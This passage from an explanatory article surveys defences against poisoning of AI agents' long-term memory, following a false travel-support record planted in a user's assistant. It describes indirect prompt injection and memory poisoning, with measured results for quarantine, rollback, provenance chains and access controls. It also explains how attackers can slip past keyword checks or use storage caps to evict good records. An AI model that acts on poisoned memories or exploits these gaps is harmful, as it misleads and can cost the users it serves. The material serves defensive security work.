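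The vendor illustrates this proposal with a short program but reports no measured results. The program uses simpler rules than the article and treats a record as risky at 50 points. A record gets 25 points if Marta hasn't confirmed it, and another 25 if it contains words such as "booking", "support" or "contact". A harmless, unconfirmed note about her hotel booking would therefore count as risky, while an unconfirmed false claim that avoids the listed words would score 25 and pass.

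More elaborate screening can also miss false statements. Aegis's four-stage check caught 83 per cent of indirect prompt injections and flagged only 1.5 per cent of harmless texts containing suspicious words, but it rejected none of Karunanidhi's 360 false statements. He argues that no check can generally tell a false statement from a true one by its text alone, since that takes outside knowledge. Marta's assistant could, for instance, look up the emergency number on the airline's website.

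Quarantine also withholds good records. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured the effect of this without any attacks. Bhowmik ran each test three times, using Mem0 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on parts of five LoCoMo conversations.

| Defence | Blocked or withheld | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Search for known injection phrases | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% |
| Model checks each turn before storage | 9 of 2,250 turns | 1.5% |
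| Model checks each retrieved record | 169 of 7,650 records | 3.0% |

None of the defences detectably reduced accuracy, though the test could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. Bhowmik also tested a provenance check, but the conversations had no source labels, so the check could never block anything. Its measured accuracy loss of zero therefore doesn't show how a working check would affect accuracy.

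The check at retrieval withheld at least one record for 14.9 per cent of the questions. In a sample of 50 withheld records, only two had content that justified withholding them. Another 26 were relevant to the question, and in 3 of these cases a correct answer became wrong. The model judged each record without seeing the question or the original conversation. Supplying both might reduce the errors, but Bhowmik did not test this and expects it to use more tokens.

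**Expiry with rollback.** A 14-day expiry on unconfirmed records would delete the record of the false provider before Marta's flight is cancelled a month later. It wouldn't help if the cancellation came only a week later, or if the assistant had already copied the claim into a newer record.

Rollback returns the memory store to its state before the bad write, so it can also remove later copies of the bad record. But someone has to notice the problem and know when it began. If the agent writes 20 records a day and Marta discovers the false provider after 30 days, a full rollback discards 600 records, nearly all of them good. Rollback also can't undo a payment that has already been made.

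Kiteworks' *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, a vendor's article about a security tool, lists rollback and quarantine among the tool's features but gives no test results. The tool also checks whether anyone has altered a record since it was written, but this check can't detect a record that was false from the start.

### Deleting what came from a bad record

Deleting the record about ABC Travel Support does not remove any summary that includes it, or any copies like those that agents stored in the *MemoryDojo* tests.

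To remove these too, the system has to know which records each new one was based on. It can then mark the bad record and everything based on it, directly or indirectly. Some marked records should be rewritten rather than deleted. If a weekly summary draws on 140 records and one is false, the system should rewrite the summary without the false record, because deleting the summary would also lose what it preserved from the other 139.

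Rebuilding a summary requires the original records. If the raw conversations expire before the memories extracted from them, as in Amazon's AgentCore, the system may have nothing to rebuild it from. If each summary is based on the one before it, a false record from March affects every later summary, and the system would have to rebuild them all.

### Enforcing rules outside the model

If a model decides what is safe to store, the text it is checking can manipulate that decision. Microsoft recommends isolating agents and users with deterministic access controls, whose decisions don't depend on the text. MemClaw, the memory service in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, uses this kind of control. Its server identifies an agent by its login credential and ignores any identity the agent claims in its request.

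To test provenance, the researchers wrote 50 chains of four records, with each record based on the one before it. The server returned every chain complete and with the right writer, at about 0.3 seconds per step. Such chains can be used to find summaries based on a bad record. However, the test program supplied the links between records, and an agent that left out a link would break the chain. Knowing who wrote a record also doesn't identify the source of its text. If Marta's assistant stores the claim about ABC Travel Support, MemClaw would correctly name her assistant as the writer, even though the claim came from elsewhere.

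A rule in software works only where developers apply it. When an agent requested a record by its identifier, the server identified the agent but didn't check whether the record belonged to another group of agents. The company fixed this a day later. In a new test, the server refused all 36 forbidden requests and allowed all 36 permitted requests across groups. The test covered only direct requests, not the searches that had also returned protected records.

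MemClaw also has trouble with corrections. It first runs a duplicate filter, which rejected 206 of 400 writes, partly because the test texts were repetitive. The correction "The official provider is the airline" differs from the false record by only a few words, so the filter could reject it and leave the false record in place. When MemClaw accepts two contradictory records, it marks the older one as outdated, as it did in all 90 such cases. This works for corrections, but it also lets an attacker override an older record.

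MemClaw's own developers ran these tests, using a single customer account. They did not test poisoning or deletion.

### Why a limit on size does not stop poisoning

Limiting the number of records reduces the overhead of memory writes, and deleting the right ones can improve accuracy. A limit does little against poisoning, because an attacker may need only one record. Each GhostWriter scenario used a single hostile message, and a store capped at 100 records still has room for what that message adds. A small store may even help the attacker, since legitimate records weakened the MINJA attack and a small store holds fewer of them.

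An attacker could also use the cap to remove good records. If a full store of 100 deletes its oldest record at each write, 100 new records replace everything Marta's assistant knew. If it deletes one at random each time, a given good record survives $m$ writes with probability

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^m$$

which is 37 per cent after 100 writes and 5 per cent after 300. Deleting the least used records is safer only if the attacker's records don't match common requests.

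This is an inference from the deletion rules rather than a measured attack. The closest evidence is Reddy's first-in-first-out store, which lost most of its good matches to artificial noise, though the agent still solved most of its tasks.

Separate limits for each source would reduce the damage. If web pages could fill only 10 of the 100 places, a thousand records from the web would displace only other web records, as long as the source labels were correct. A single false record about ABC Travel Support would still fit within the web limit.
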